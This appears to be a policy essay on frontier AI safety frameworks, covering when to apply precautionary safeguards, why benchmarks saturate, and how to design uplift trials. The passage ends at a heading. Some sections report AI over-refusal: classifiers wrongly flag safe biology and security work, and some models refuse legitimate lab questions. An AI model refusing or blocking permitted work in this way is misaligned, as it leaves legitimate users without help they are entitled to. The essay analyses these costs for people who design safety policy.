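Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, L the loss that the safeguards would avert if it has, and C the cost of the safeguards. Leaving the safeguards off has an expected loss of pL, so the developer should apply them when pL is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

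Take p = 0.2, L = 100 and C = 10, in whatever unit makes losses and costs comparable.

| | Crossed (20%) | Not crossed (80%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the safeguards | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Leave them off | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Know the truth, then decide | 10 | 0 | 2 |

The developer should apply the safeguards here, although the model has probably not crossed the threshold. The developer doesn't need a precise estimate of the probability that the model has crossed it, only a judgement that this probability is above 10%.

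With perfect information, the developer would pay for safeguards only in the 20% of cases that need them, at an expected cost of 2. A test can therefore save at most 10 − 2 = 8, so it is worth running only if its total cost, including delay, is less than 8. If holding the model back costs 1 a week, a perfect test that takes nine weeks costs more than it saves, even if running it is free.

Real tests are worth less. The good test from the previous section, which has informative likelihood ratios, lowers the expected loss to 3.7, so it is worth 6.3. An expected loss of 1 comes from models that crossed the threshold but scored low and so got no safeguards, and the other 2.7 comes from applying safeguards in the 27% of cases with a high score. The saturated test lowers the expected loss only to 9.78, so it is worth about 0.2. Almost every model scores high on it, so the developer would almost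 always apply the safeguards, as it would have without the test.

A developer can also apply the safeguards first and keep testing, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. A reassuring result then saves only the cost of the safeguards from that point on, but the model isn't used without safeguards during testing. Further testing for the same threshold becomes less valuable as a crossing becomes more likely. At p = 0.9, even perfect information is worth only 1, and the money would be better spent on tests for the next threshold.

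The rule's weakness is that L is a guess. For harm that OpenAI would call severe, L could be far above 100. If L were 10,000 in the example, the developer should apply the safeguards whenever p was above 0.1%, which could include models that few people would worry about. But L covers only the harm that the safeguards would prevent, so it is smaller if attackers can get around them or if another company offers the same ability without safeguards.

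A company also bears most of C, while other people bear most of L, so it will apply safeguards too rarely if it counts only its own gains and losses. This incentive is a good reason to commit to the precautionary default before anyone knows which model will trigger it.

### Legitimate users and tiered access

Part of C falls on people who have done nothing wrong. In ChatGPT agent, one classifier picks out conversations about biology and a second model classifies their content as dangerous or safe. In tests on deliberately hard examples, the second model caught 84% of the dangerous content, but about 35% of the content it flagged was safe. OpenAI had chosen to catch more dangerous content even though this meant blocking some safe uses. Of 179 submissions from expert testers, 25 were complaints that the model had been too cautious about safe biology.

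Ordinary conversations are easier to judge than these examples, but far fewer of them are dangerous. Suppose 1 in 1,000 biology conversations is dangerous, and a monitor catches 84% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. About 92% of its flags would be wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a flag leads to, because a delayed answer is only a nuisance but a banned account can end someone's project.

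The burden also depends on how a company trains each model. OpenAI treated its GPT-5 models as High in biology, but their refusal rates varied widely on one set of laboratory questions. GPT-5.2-Codex refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 0.1% of the time, GPT-5.3-Codex 8.3% and GPT-5.2 Thinking 30%. Some of those refusals may have been appropriate, since the questions concern steps in making a biological threat. But refusals also make it harder to measure what a model can do, so OpenAI counts them as correct answers when it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold.

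According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop an agent's task, including long-running work unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the flagged action, but a task started by a customer's software through OpenAI's API stops. Such safeguards can do harm when they block legitimate security work, because people who find vulnerabilities in order to fix them use much the same techniques as attackers.

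Developers can reduce this burden by giving different users different access. Anthropic exempts some organisations from certain classifier blocks after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its rules. It still monitors them and can restore the blocks. The ChatGPT agent system card describes a similar programme for biodefence and the life sciences, in which approved customers would get detailed answers on dual-use research but no help with weapons. OpenAI was more permissive with GPT-5.3-Codex, giving all logged-in users its advanced cyber abilities by default. People who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity to keep them, and OpenAI sent some high-risk requests to a weaker model.

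Tiered access works well for a hospital laboratory or a security company, but less well for a student or independent researcher who has no established relationship with the developer. It also creates accounts that are worth stealing, and OpenAI lists account takeover as one way an attacker might try to get around its biological safeguards. Tiered access hardly helps with a threshold like automated AI research, because much of the risk comes from the developer's own use of the model, where there is no outside customer to vet.

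### One tier at a time

The rule pL > C assumes that the developer has safeguards to apply. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic set out ASL-3 in detail and estimated that the security standard would occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. For the higher biological threshold, it said only that it expected to require ASL-4 protections and would describe them later. OpenAI had the same problem at the Critical level with Astra.

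If the next tier of safeguards doesn't exist, a developer that decides not to carry on without it has to withhold the model or stop developing it, which usually costs far more than adding a classifier. If C rises from 10 to 30 in the example, leaving the safeguards off becomes the cheaper choice, although the danger hasn't changed. A developer can thus make carrying on without the next tier look reasonable by failing to prepare it.

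Anthropic's policy covered a shorter gap, in which the company knew what safeguards it needed but didn't have them ready. It could block answers in the dangerous field, send those questions to a weaker model, or keep the weights on an isolated network. If none of this was enough, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights, depending on which protection was missing. It would also pause training on any model at least as capable until its security was adequate. Anthropic expected to need these stronger restrictions rarely, but they provide a fallback if a company treats a threshold as crossed, as a precaution, before its safeguards are ready.

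The precautionary label doesn't show how far past the threshold a model might be. OpenAI used almost the same words to justify treating GPT-5 as High in biology as it had used for ChatGPT agent, and it treated GPT-5.3-Codex the same way six months later. Someone who knows only the label can't tell whether the later models were slightly or much more dangerous.

How far a model is past a threshold matters because developers build safeguards against particular attackers. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't significantly help them do harm. That testing was still informative for Opus 4. The model stayed clearly below the rule-out mark on four of six computational biology tasks, and an expert who spent two days trying to design new weapons with it found it about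 as helpful as Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4.6 passed the mark on all six tasks. A developer can therefore treat a model as just past the lower threshold when it has already crossed the higher one, leaving it with safeguards too weak for that level.

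## Harder benchmarks

Precautionary treatment determines which safeguards a model gets, but the developer still doesn't know how far past the threshold the model is. A harder benchmark can narrow this down if it contains tasks that today's models fail and a more dangerous model would pass. Developers already replace saturated tests informally, and a framework could commit them to doing so. But models have been saturating new benchmarks within months, so the commitment would do little unless the replacement is ready in time.

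### Building a replacement

The new tasks should be harder than the old ones and also closer to the threat. METR used three such tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released to vetted customers in September 2026. In the first, Sunlight, the model does open-ended research and writes a report. The second is a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition in AI research and development. The third tests conceptual reasoning with a dataset of rated arguments. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.1 was markedly better at the speedrun than the company's two strongest public models, but below expert level on the other two tests, which require the most judgement.

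Tasks with a clear numerical score are the easiest to grade, and models are also best at them. METR suspects that much real AI research offers sparser and more expensive feedback than evaluations usually do. A developer that picks tasks because they are easy to grade will therefore get a benchmark that saturates early and leaves out much of AI research. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised the model's training for tasks like the speedrun, in which case the score would overstate the model's wider ability.

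Benchmark builders then need to know how well people do under conditions comparable to the model's. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on LessWrong, estimates that on one biology task the human participants had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. The model was allowed a million tokens (the units of text it reads and writes), which the critique prices at $50. At the $150 to $250 an hour it gives for a research scientist, $50 buys 12 to 20 minutes of work. A model that scores below people on such a budget may be less able, or it may just have had fewer resources. Another task, predicting whether altered virus shells will still package properly, has no human baseline.

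The questions also have to stay out of training data. R&D World, a trade publication, warns of memorisation in SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-repair problems, and of contamination in BrowseComp, a test of web research. Anthropic re-scored SWE-bench Pro with a filter for memorised problems and found that its model kept its lead. This is reassuring about how models rank, but memorisation could still push every model's score past a fixed threshold without changing their order. Keeping the questions private helps, but then fewer people can find mistakes in them.

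Safeguards can also stop outside testers from measuring a model's capabilities, even when the testers have their own private questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, describes several organisations that couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards. The model refused some prompts, and the system sent others to the weaker Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Low scores obtained this way don't show what the model can do without its safeguards, so evaluators need access to a version that doesn't refuse.

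The developer should fix the test conditions and the score that would count before anyone runs the test. R&D World reported that Opus 4.8's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 74.6% to 82.7% when Anthropic switched to a different scaffold. If the mark had been 80%, the choice of scaffold would have decided the result. Refusals also affect scores. Fable 5 refused in 20.9% of trials and scored 84.3%, while Mythos 5, which has identical weights, scored 88.0%. To rule out a threshold, developers should count the best score from any available scaffold with refusals switched off, since a determined attacker would also look for that combination.

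### Errors in the answer key

Hard questions are difficult to check because few people can answer them. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. In June 2026, it published a corrected edition of the top level, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which has 43 problems instead of the original 50.

In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 software-repair problems, by examining 138 that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of those 138 had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If correct solutions always fail on those problems, a perfect programmer who had never seen the tests would score at most 84%. A higher score would then be a reason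 to suspect memorisation, and OpenAI did find that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

The direction of errors in a benchmark's answer key matters more for a safety framework than for a leaderboard. Accepting wrong answers makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which wastes money on safeguards, but rejecting right answers can keep a dangerous model below the threshold indefinitely. As models improve, flawed problems make up a growing share of those left unsolved. Once a model has solved nearly all the sound problems, most of the remaining ones are flawed, so some of the apparent headroom comes from errors in the answer key.

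### How long replacements last

Some recent benchmarks were hard when they came out and didn't stay hard:

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | About 20%, 2024 | Saturated | 15 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6% on the corrected set, September 2026 | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | Under 6 months |

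CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. The CORE-Bench figures come from an essay on 53AI, a Chinese website. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports the FrontierMath scores. GPT-6 Astra achieved the later score and afterwards solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because some problems were corrected between editions, but those corrections can't explain a rise from 5% to 97.6%.

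ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test), which treats every developer's model alike. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also gives a score of 99.9% on a different harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The standard harness is the right one for comparing models, but a safety framework that has to rule out a capability should use the 99.9% score. By that score, ARC-AGI-3 was saturated within six months.

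None of these benchmarks measures a dangerous ability. One that did could easily stop being informative sooner, since developers may no longer be able to rule out the ability at a score well below 100%. Low scores are also a poor guide to how much time is left. The best ARC-AGI-3 score on the standard harness took four months to rise from 0.5% to 30%, then about six weeks to reach 62.7%.

### The cost of length

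Another way to make tasks harder is to make them longer. METR arranges its tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Headroom can then be measured in task length, and people can plan around it because time horizons have grown at a fairly steady exponential rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of about four months using a stricter 80% success threshold.

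If METR made its longest tasks ten times longer, the length of task that models can complete would have to double about 3.3 times (log₂ 10) to catch up. The new tasks would stay informative for about 13 months if that length doubles every four months, or just under 10 months if it doubles every 89 days. But if METR needed six months to build them and started only when the old ones stopped being informative, they would be useful for only about 7 months or less than 4. A hundredfold increase would add only twice as many doublings as a tenfold one, and the longest tasks would each take a person about 40 working weeks.

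METR is already at this limit. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks, and gives the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, only as "at least" 16 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. If a model solves three of those five, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. The lengths of most long tasks are also estimates, because few have measured human times.

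Measuring those times is expensive. A task ten times as long as 16 hours would take one person four working weeks. With 20 such tasks and three people on each, METR would need 9,600 hours of skilled work, or $1.4 million to $2.4 million at the hourly rates above, before counting people who give up or fail. A large developer could easily afford that. Finding 60 suitable experts with a free month is probably harder, and a model may double its time horizon while they work.

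### CoBench, built from Anthropic's own work

After its older AI research tests had saturated, Anthropic built CoBench, a benchmark made from problems its engineers had already solved. The model being tested gets the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents as they were at an earlier date, and has to find the root cause of a problem. Another model then grades its answer against the cause the engineers identified, which isn't in the historical material.

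CoBench's design avoids several of the faults above. People have done every task, the questions are private, and the work is part of the job that the threshold describes. But it leaves out deciding what is worth studying, because the tasks involve diagnosing a known problem. AI could also meet Anthropic's threshold by doubling the pace of progress, which CoBench doesn't measure.

Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, "and potentially much higher". On that view, a score below 85% rules out this ability. The September system card repeats the figure from the August risk report without deriving it. A threshold below 100% makes sense because an able researcher might miss some causes and the grader might reject some good answers. The reason for choosing 85% over 75% is less clear, and a 75% threshold would leave much less headroom.

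In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi gives the August report's scores as 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release. He calls the last figure remarkably high. Anthropic had left out the tasks that Mythos Preview already did reliably, so the percentages understate how much of this work the models can do. If, hypothetically, that filter removed half of the original tasks and Model 2 can do all of those, it would have scored 81.4% on the full set, close to the mark.

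Removing easy tasks is a good way to restore headroom, but it changes what a score of 85% means. If Anthropic removed the tasks that Model 2 does reliably and kept the 85% mark, the same models would score lower and the mark would be harder to reach. The company would need to justify the mark again each time it changed the tasks.

Broken problems could have the same effect. If CoBench had as high a share of them as the SWE-bench Verified audit implies, even a perfect researcher would score about 84%, just below the 85% mark. I know of no evidence that it does, and a model comparing explanations makes different mistakes from an automatic software test. But the mark is close enough to a perfect score that the benchmark's error rate should be published alongside it.

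CoBench doesn't always rank models the way Anthropic's staff do. In a later run on a slightly larger set, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than Claude Opus 5, although the staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have run shorter investigations on the same token budget, but doubts that this affected its score much. Its score was still far enough below the mark for Anthropic to count it as further evidence against full replacement.

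How long CoBench will last is uncertain. Model 2 scored 8 points higher than Mythos Preview did about three months earlier. At that pace, models would gain the remaining 22 points in about nine months. But Model 2 also scored 12.5 points higher than Mythos 5, which came out in June, little more than a month earlier. At that pace, the remaining points would take two months. Anthropic doesn't treat the benchmark as a full replacement for the evidence it lost. The risk report expresses less confidence about Model 2 than earlier reports did about their models, because the most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities," as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

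### Measures without a fixed ceiling

A capability index combines many benchmarks into one number, using a statistical method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. In a simple version, the expected score is an S-shaped function of ability minus difficulty. Two models whose abilities differ by 1 would score 98.2% and 99.3% on a benchmark that is far too easy for both (gaps of 4 and 5), but 38% and 62% on one whose difficulty is midway between their abilities. The index can register the difference as long as somebody keeps adding benchmarks whose difficulty is close to the models' abilities.

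In cybersecurity, many of the tests people first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to saturated, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. On CyberGym, for example, R&D World lists scores of 83% for Mythos and 81.8% for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's cyber index now shows a large gap between the two models in developing exploits, because it includes newer, unsaturated benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. An index has no ceiling of its own, but it still depends on a supply of harder tests, and it can't correct earlier decisions that relied on saturated ones.

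Anthropic maintains its own index, based on internal benchmark results, with Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed at 130:

| Model | Index | 95% interval | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30–165.46 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35–167.11 | 64 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20–169.00 | 46 |

Anthropic gets the intervals by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. These models' scores span 2.5 points, while the interval for Mythos 5.1 is almost 11 points wide. The index is better at showing a trend over many models than at distinguishing two models with similar scores. Anthropic uses the trend as evidence on whether AI progress has sped up. It interprets the results as a one-time jump with Mythos Preview, followed by progress at about the earlier pace.

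However, an index doesn't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, because no one knows which value corresponds to replacing a research team or helping a novice make a weapon. It can also underrate a specialised model. Model 2 had a large lead on CoBench but was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index, a gap thezvi equates with about a month of progress. He suspects that Anthropic didn't give the model the broad skills the index measures. Underrating such a model would be a problem for a framework concerned with AI research speeding up inside the company.

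Open problems have no ceiling, and their answers can't have leaked because no one has solved them. If a model solves one under controlled conditions, that is strong evidence of ability. Failure is much less informative, because human experts have failed too, and a developer needs informative failures to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Each problem also works only once, so developers can't repeat the test on the next model and compare results. I would use open problems to look for signs that a model has crossed a threshold, but I wouldn't accept a lack of solutions as evidence that it hasn't.

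### Terms for a usable commitment

A promise to "develop improved evaluations" is almost impossible to break, because any new test would satisfy it. A usable commitment needs to state how little headroom the current test can have left before work on a replacement starts, when the replacement must be finished, and what rule applies until it is ready.

When a test suite measures task length, the developer can calculate when to start building its replacement. If the replacement takes six months to build and time horizons double every four months, work has to start while the suite still has 1.5 doublings left. At that point, the best model's time horizon is about 35% of the longest length the suite can measure reliably, or 5.7 hours for METR's suite, which has a 16-hour limit. If time horizons double every 89 days, the threshold drops to 24%, or 3.9 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November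 2025, had a time horizon of 5.3 hours in METR's January table, though METR later corrected recent values downwards by up to 20%. By March 2026, METR was testing a model that its suite could barely measure. Opus 4.5 would have triggered the 3.9-hour threshold only about four months before that, too late for a replacement that takes six months to build, and the 5.7-hour threshold would have started the work later still. A single new model can use up several months' worth of the suite's remaining range, so a developer should start earlier than the calculation suggests.

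Percentage scores are harder to convert into months. A crude but checkable rule is to start building the next benchmark when a model reaches half the mark. For CoBench that would be 42.5%, which both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 had passed before Anthropic published the benchmark, so work on its successor should already have been under way. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes another model that Anthropic has since released in the same line. Waiting for one benchmark to run out before starting the next could easily leave several models without an informative test.

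Six months is a reasonable deadline for a benchmark made from existing work, such as CoBench. Most of Anthropic's AI research tests had stopped being informative by February 2026, and CoBench appeared in the company's risk report that August. Month-long tasks with human baselines may take more time, so developers should start work on them earlier and still set a deadline.

During the gap, the developer shouldn't count a score on the old benchmark as evidence that a model is below the threshold, and should apply precautionary treatment unless other evidence rules out that the model has reached it. Anthropic faced a similar case when it tested Mythos 5.1's ability to run influence campaigns. A version of the model that almost never refuses scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the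 test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. That seems fair, but a framework should state in advance which safeguards follow from an inconclusive result.

A gap rule also gives the developer a reason to finish the new test quickly, since a working test may let it drop safeguards it doesn't need. But it also rewards the developer for a test that models fail for the wrong reasons, such as broken questions or a small token budget. The developer should therefore set the pass mark before its newest model takes the test, and have someone outside the company check a sample of the answers. It should also give the test to competent people who haven't seen the problems. If Anthropic's engineers, working on one another's old problems, can't reach 85% on CoBench, a model's failure to reach it is only weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

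## Mandatory uplift trials

An uplift trial gives some people the model, withholds it from others and compares what they achieve. It therefore measures uplift, which benchmarks don't, however hard they are. Anthropic has argued that a quiz isn't enough to judge biological risk, and that tests should involve real people, resemble the feared scenario and compare the model with the easiest alternative, the internet.

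Requiring such trials would be a big change for most developers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers, and only Anthropic had reported a trial.

### How a trial works

The researchers recruit people who resemble those the threshold describes. For a threshold about novices, they recruit people with a little scientific training and turn away anyone with too much. They randomly assign each person to one of two groups, called arms. One arm gets the model, and the other gets ordinary tools, usually the internet without its AI features. If people chose their own arm, the keener or more skilled ones might all pick the model. Random assignment spreads these differences roughly evenly, so a large gap between the arms probably comes from the model.

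Both arms get the same task and the same amount of time, and graders score the results without knowing who had the model. The participants do know, because there is no placebo for a chatbot, so their expectations may account for part of the effect. The researchers then compare the arms. If 10% succeed with the model and 5% without it, the difference is 5 percentage points and the ratio is 2. Before the trial, the researchers should choose and publicly register the main outcome and the result that would count as dangerous, so that they can't pick whichever comparison looks best.

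The result of an uplift trial depends on things no benchmark measures, such as whether people ask the model useful questions, notice its mistakes and manage to physically carry out its advice.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest public trial of novices in a physical biology laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

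Participants got safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models, but no instructions for the experiments. They had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could repeat each task as often as they liked over 39 four-hour sessions. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both arms, so the staff who assessed them couldn't tell which arm each came from.

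The main outcome was completing all three central tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with the models considerably reducing people's chances of success or more than doubling them.

People with models succeeded more often in four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with models than without got at least that far.

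Because so few people finished, the researchers later pooled the five tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of any benefit. (The upper limit matches the one for the main outcome by coincidence.) This is the best single summary of the trial, though an analysis chosen after a disappointing main result deserves less trust than a planned one. Multiplying the ratio across tasks also doesn't give the effect on a whole project. Three independent tasks at 1.42 each would give a ratio of 2.9, but the researchers' estimate for completing the three central tasks was only 1.32.

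The usage records suggest why strong models helped so little. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful source. Of those with models, 40% never uploaded an image, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The models gave usable step-by-step help with that task. For another task, they often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not have been able to recognise the errors.

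Similar models had a much larger effect on computer-based work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology questions and design problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. With models, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The design was weaker than Hong's, because the ten people who did six of the eight sets of tasks alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order. But the difference in tasks probably matters more. Models are good at answering written questions, and they often scored higher alone than novices did with their help.

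If a framework had promised "an uplift trial" without specifying the task, the trial could have produced a ratio of about 4 or about 1.4 with models from the same summer, depending on the task chosen.

### Planning trials and their marks

Anthropic's planning trials of Opus 4 and its predecessors fall between these two, since writing a plan takes longer than answering questions but involves no laboratory work. Consultants at Deloitte graded the plans.

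| Tools | Average score | Ratio to internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (earlier round) | | 1.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

With only 8 to 10 people in each group, the trial could show that Opus 4 helped, but not whether the true ratio was above or below Anthropic's 2.8 mark. If ±13% is the standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the Opus 4 ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If ±13% is the uncertainty in the average, the interval is wider still. Anthropic was right not to treat the measured ratio of 2.53 as clearance, even though it was below 2.8.

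Another problem is that no model could have reached Anthropic's upper mark, a ratio of 5. The control group scored 25% and nobody can score above 100%, so the highest possible ratio was 4. Anthropic's alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was reachable if it means a score of 80%, but not if it means a gap of 80 percentage points.

A ratio can saturate like a benchmark. If the score of people using only the internet rose to 40%, the highest possible ratio would be 2.5, and even a model that wrote perfect plans would fall in Anthropic's acceptable range. Developers should set a threshold for the absolute score as well as for the ratio.

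The control group may well improve, because AI keeps spreading into ordinary tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines now expose control participants to AI, and that participants can also use commercial models after hours. In Hong's trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet arm admitted to occasional AI use, but excluding them didn't change the results. The developer also has to decide what "without the model" means. Anthropic measured success relative to the tools of 2023. Comparing each new model with last year's models instead would make every step look small, even if the total gain were large.

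Anthropic has since run trials with 2026 models, but it measured critical errors, which can't be compared with the 2.8 mark. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, participants in a virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors with that model, compared with 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The fall to 4.3 suggests that Mythos Preview helps more. But participants made fewer errors with the older Opus 4.5 than with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had called its strongest biology model at the time, so a difference of one error may be noise. No laboratory trial of novices with a 2026 model appears to have been published.

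### A larger trial at Amazon

In Amazon's planning trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts were recruited to write chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans. The trial tested an unnamed model that Amazon had not yet released. One group planned with only the internet, one had the model from the start, and one planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second. This design separates the model's help with creating a plan from its help with improving one.

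Amazon decided in advance that an improvement would count as material only if it was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, amounted to at least 10% of the scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. Only the radiological field met these criteria. Chemistry did not, although expert graders rated 69% of the model-assisted chemical plans as containing expert-level instruction, the highest share of the four fields. A test of the model's advice alone would have ranked chemistry at least as high as the radiological field.

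Amazon then added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content filters. When it repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is a good example of a trial changing a decision before release.

Amazon's rule is better at confirming uplift than at ruling it out. An attacker needs only one kind of help, so a model that greatly helps people start from nothing can be dangerous even if it does little for existing plans. In at least one field, the two kinds of help moved significantly in opposite directions, a result the rule would not count as material. The correction for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms but also makes the rule miss more real effects. When a field's result is not statistically significant, the rule treats it the same way whether the model has no effect or the trial was too small to detect one.

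### How many people a trial needs

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. If p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each arm is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

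where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², and the two numbers come from the 5% and the 80%. To detect a rise from 5% to 15%, a trial needs about 140 people per arm. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, it needs about 430, because halving the difference quadruples the last term.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials or were running one, and the median trial had 110 participants. With 55 participants in each arm and a 5% success rate without the model, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting the model's effect only if the model raises the success rate to at least about 23%.

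Hong and colleagues chose their sample size expecting 18.8% of people to complete the central tasks without models and 40.4% with them, and 75 people per arm is plenty to detect a gap that wide. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be much harder. Only 6.6% of the internet arm completed them, and at that rate the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%.

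If models had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have missed the effect 64% of the time. Suppose doubling the odds is the threshold, and a developer starts from a 20% probability that its model has crossed it. If harmless models produce a null result 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a null result is 0.64/0.95, or 0.67, so the probability falls only to 14%. A null result from a trial with 80% power would have lowered it to 5%.

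*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines, recommends accepting only a 0.5% chance of a false alarm before claiming a new effect. At that threshold, the trials above would need about 230 and 730 people per arm. The threshold is sensible for a scientific claim that AI helps people, but a developer who used it for safety testing without enlarging the trial would be more likely to miss a dangerous effect.

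A safety framework should instead ask whether the trial has excluded a dangerous effect. The test is whether the upper end of the confidence interval lies below the mark, as opposed to whether the interval includes zero. With success at 5% without the model, and again aiming for 80% power, that takes these numbers:

| Aim of the trial | People per arm |
|---|---|
| Detect a rise from 5% to 15% | 140 |
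| Detect a rise from 5% to 10% | 430 |
| Exclude a rise of 5 points, if the model has no effect | 300 |
| Exclude a rise of 5 points, if the true rise is 2 points | 980 |

The last row is a problem because models that help a little are the most likely case, and clearing one takes nearly 2,000 people in total. Under this rule, a null result from a small trial can't clear a model, so developers have a reason to run larger trials.

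Developers need fewer participants if they score progress through a task's steps instead of counting only complete successes. If a model raises the average score by 0.8 standard deviations, about 25 people per arm are enough to detect it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025) argues that a good study should aim for a rich record of how people use the system, with measurements at key points, rather than a single verdict on whether uplift occurred. Such a record is better for finding out where a model helps, but if a framework's safeguards depend on a verdict, someone still has to decide how much progress is too much.

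Even a very large trial can miss uplift that it wasn't designed to test. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to a weapon doesn't rule out uplift on routes nobody studied. Another thought that newcomers to AI might show little uplift in a trial but much more after six months of practice. A released model stays in use for years, so its developer needs to know what people will achieve once they have learned to use it. Training participants first, or recruiting people who already use AI well, comes closer to measuring this than testing beginners does.

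### Months of delay, and a bill

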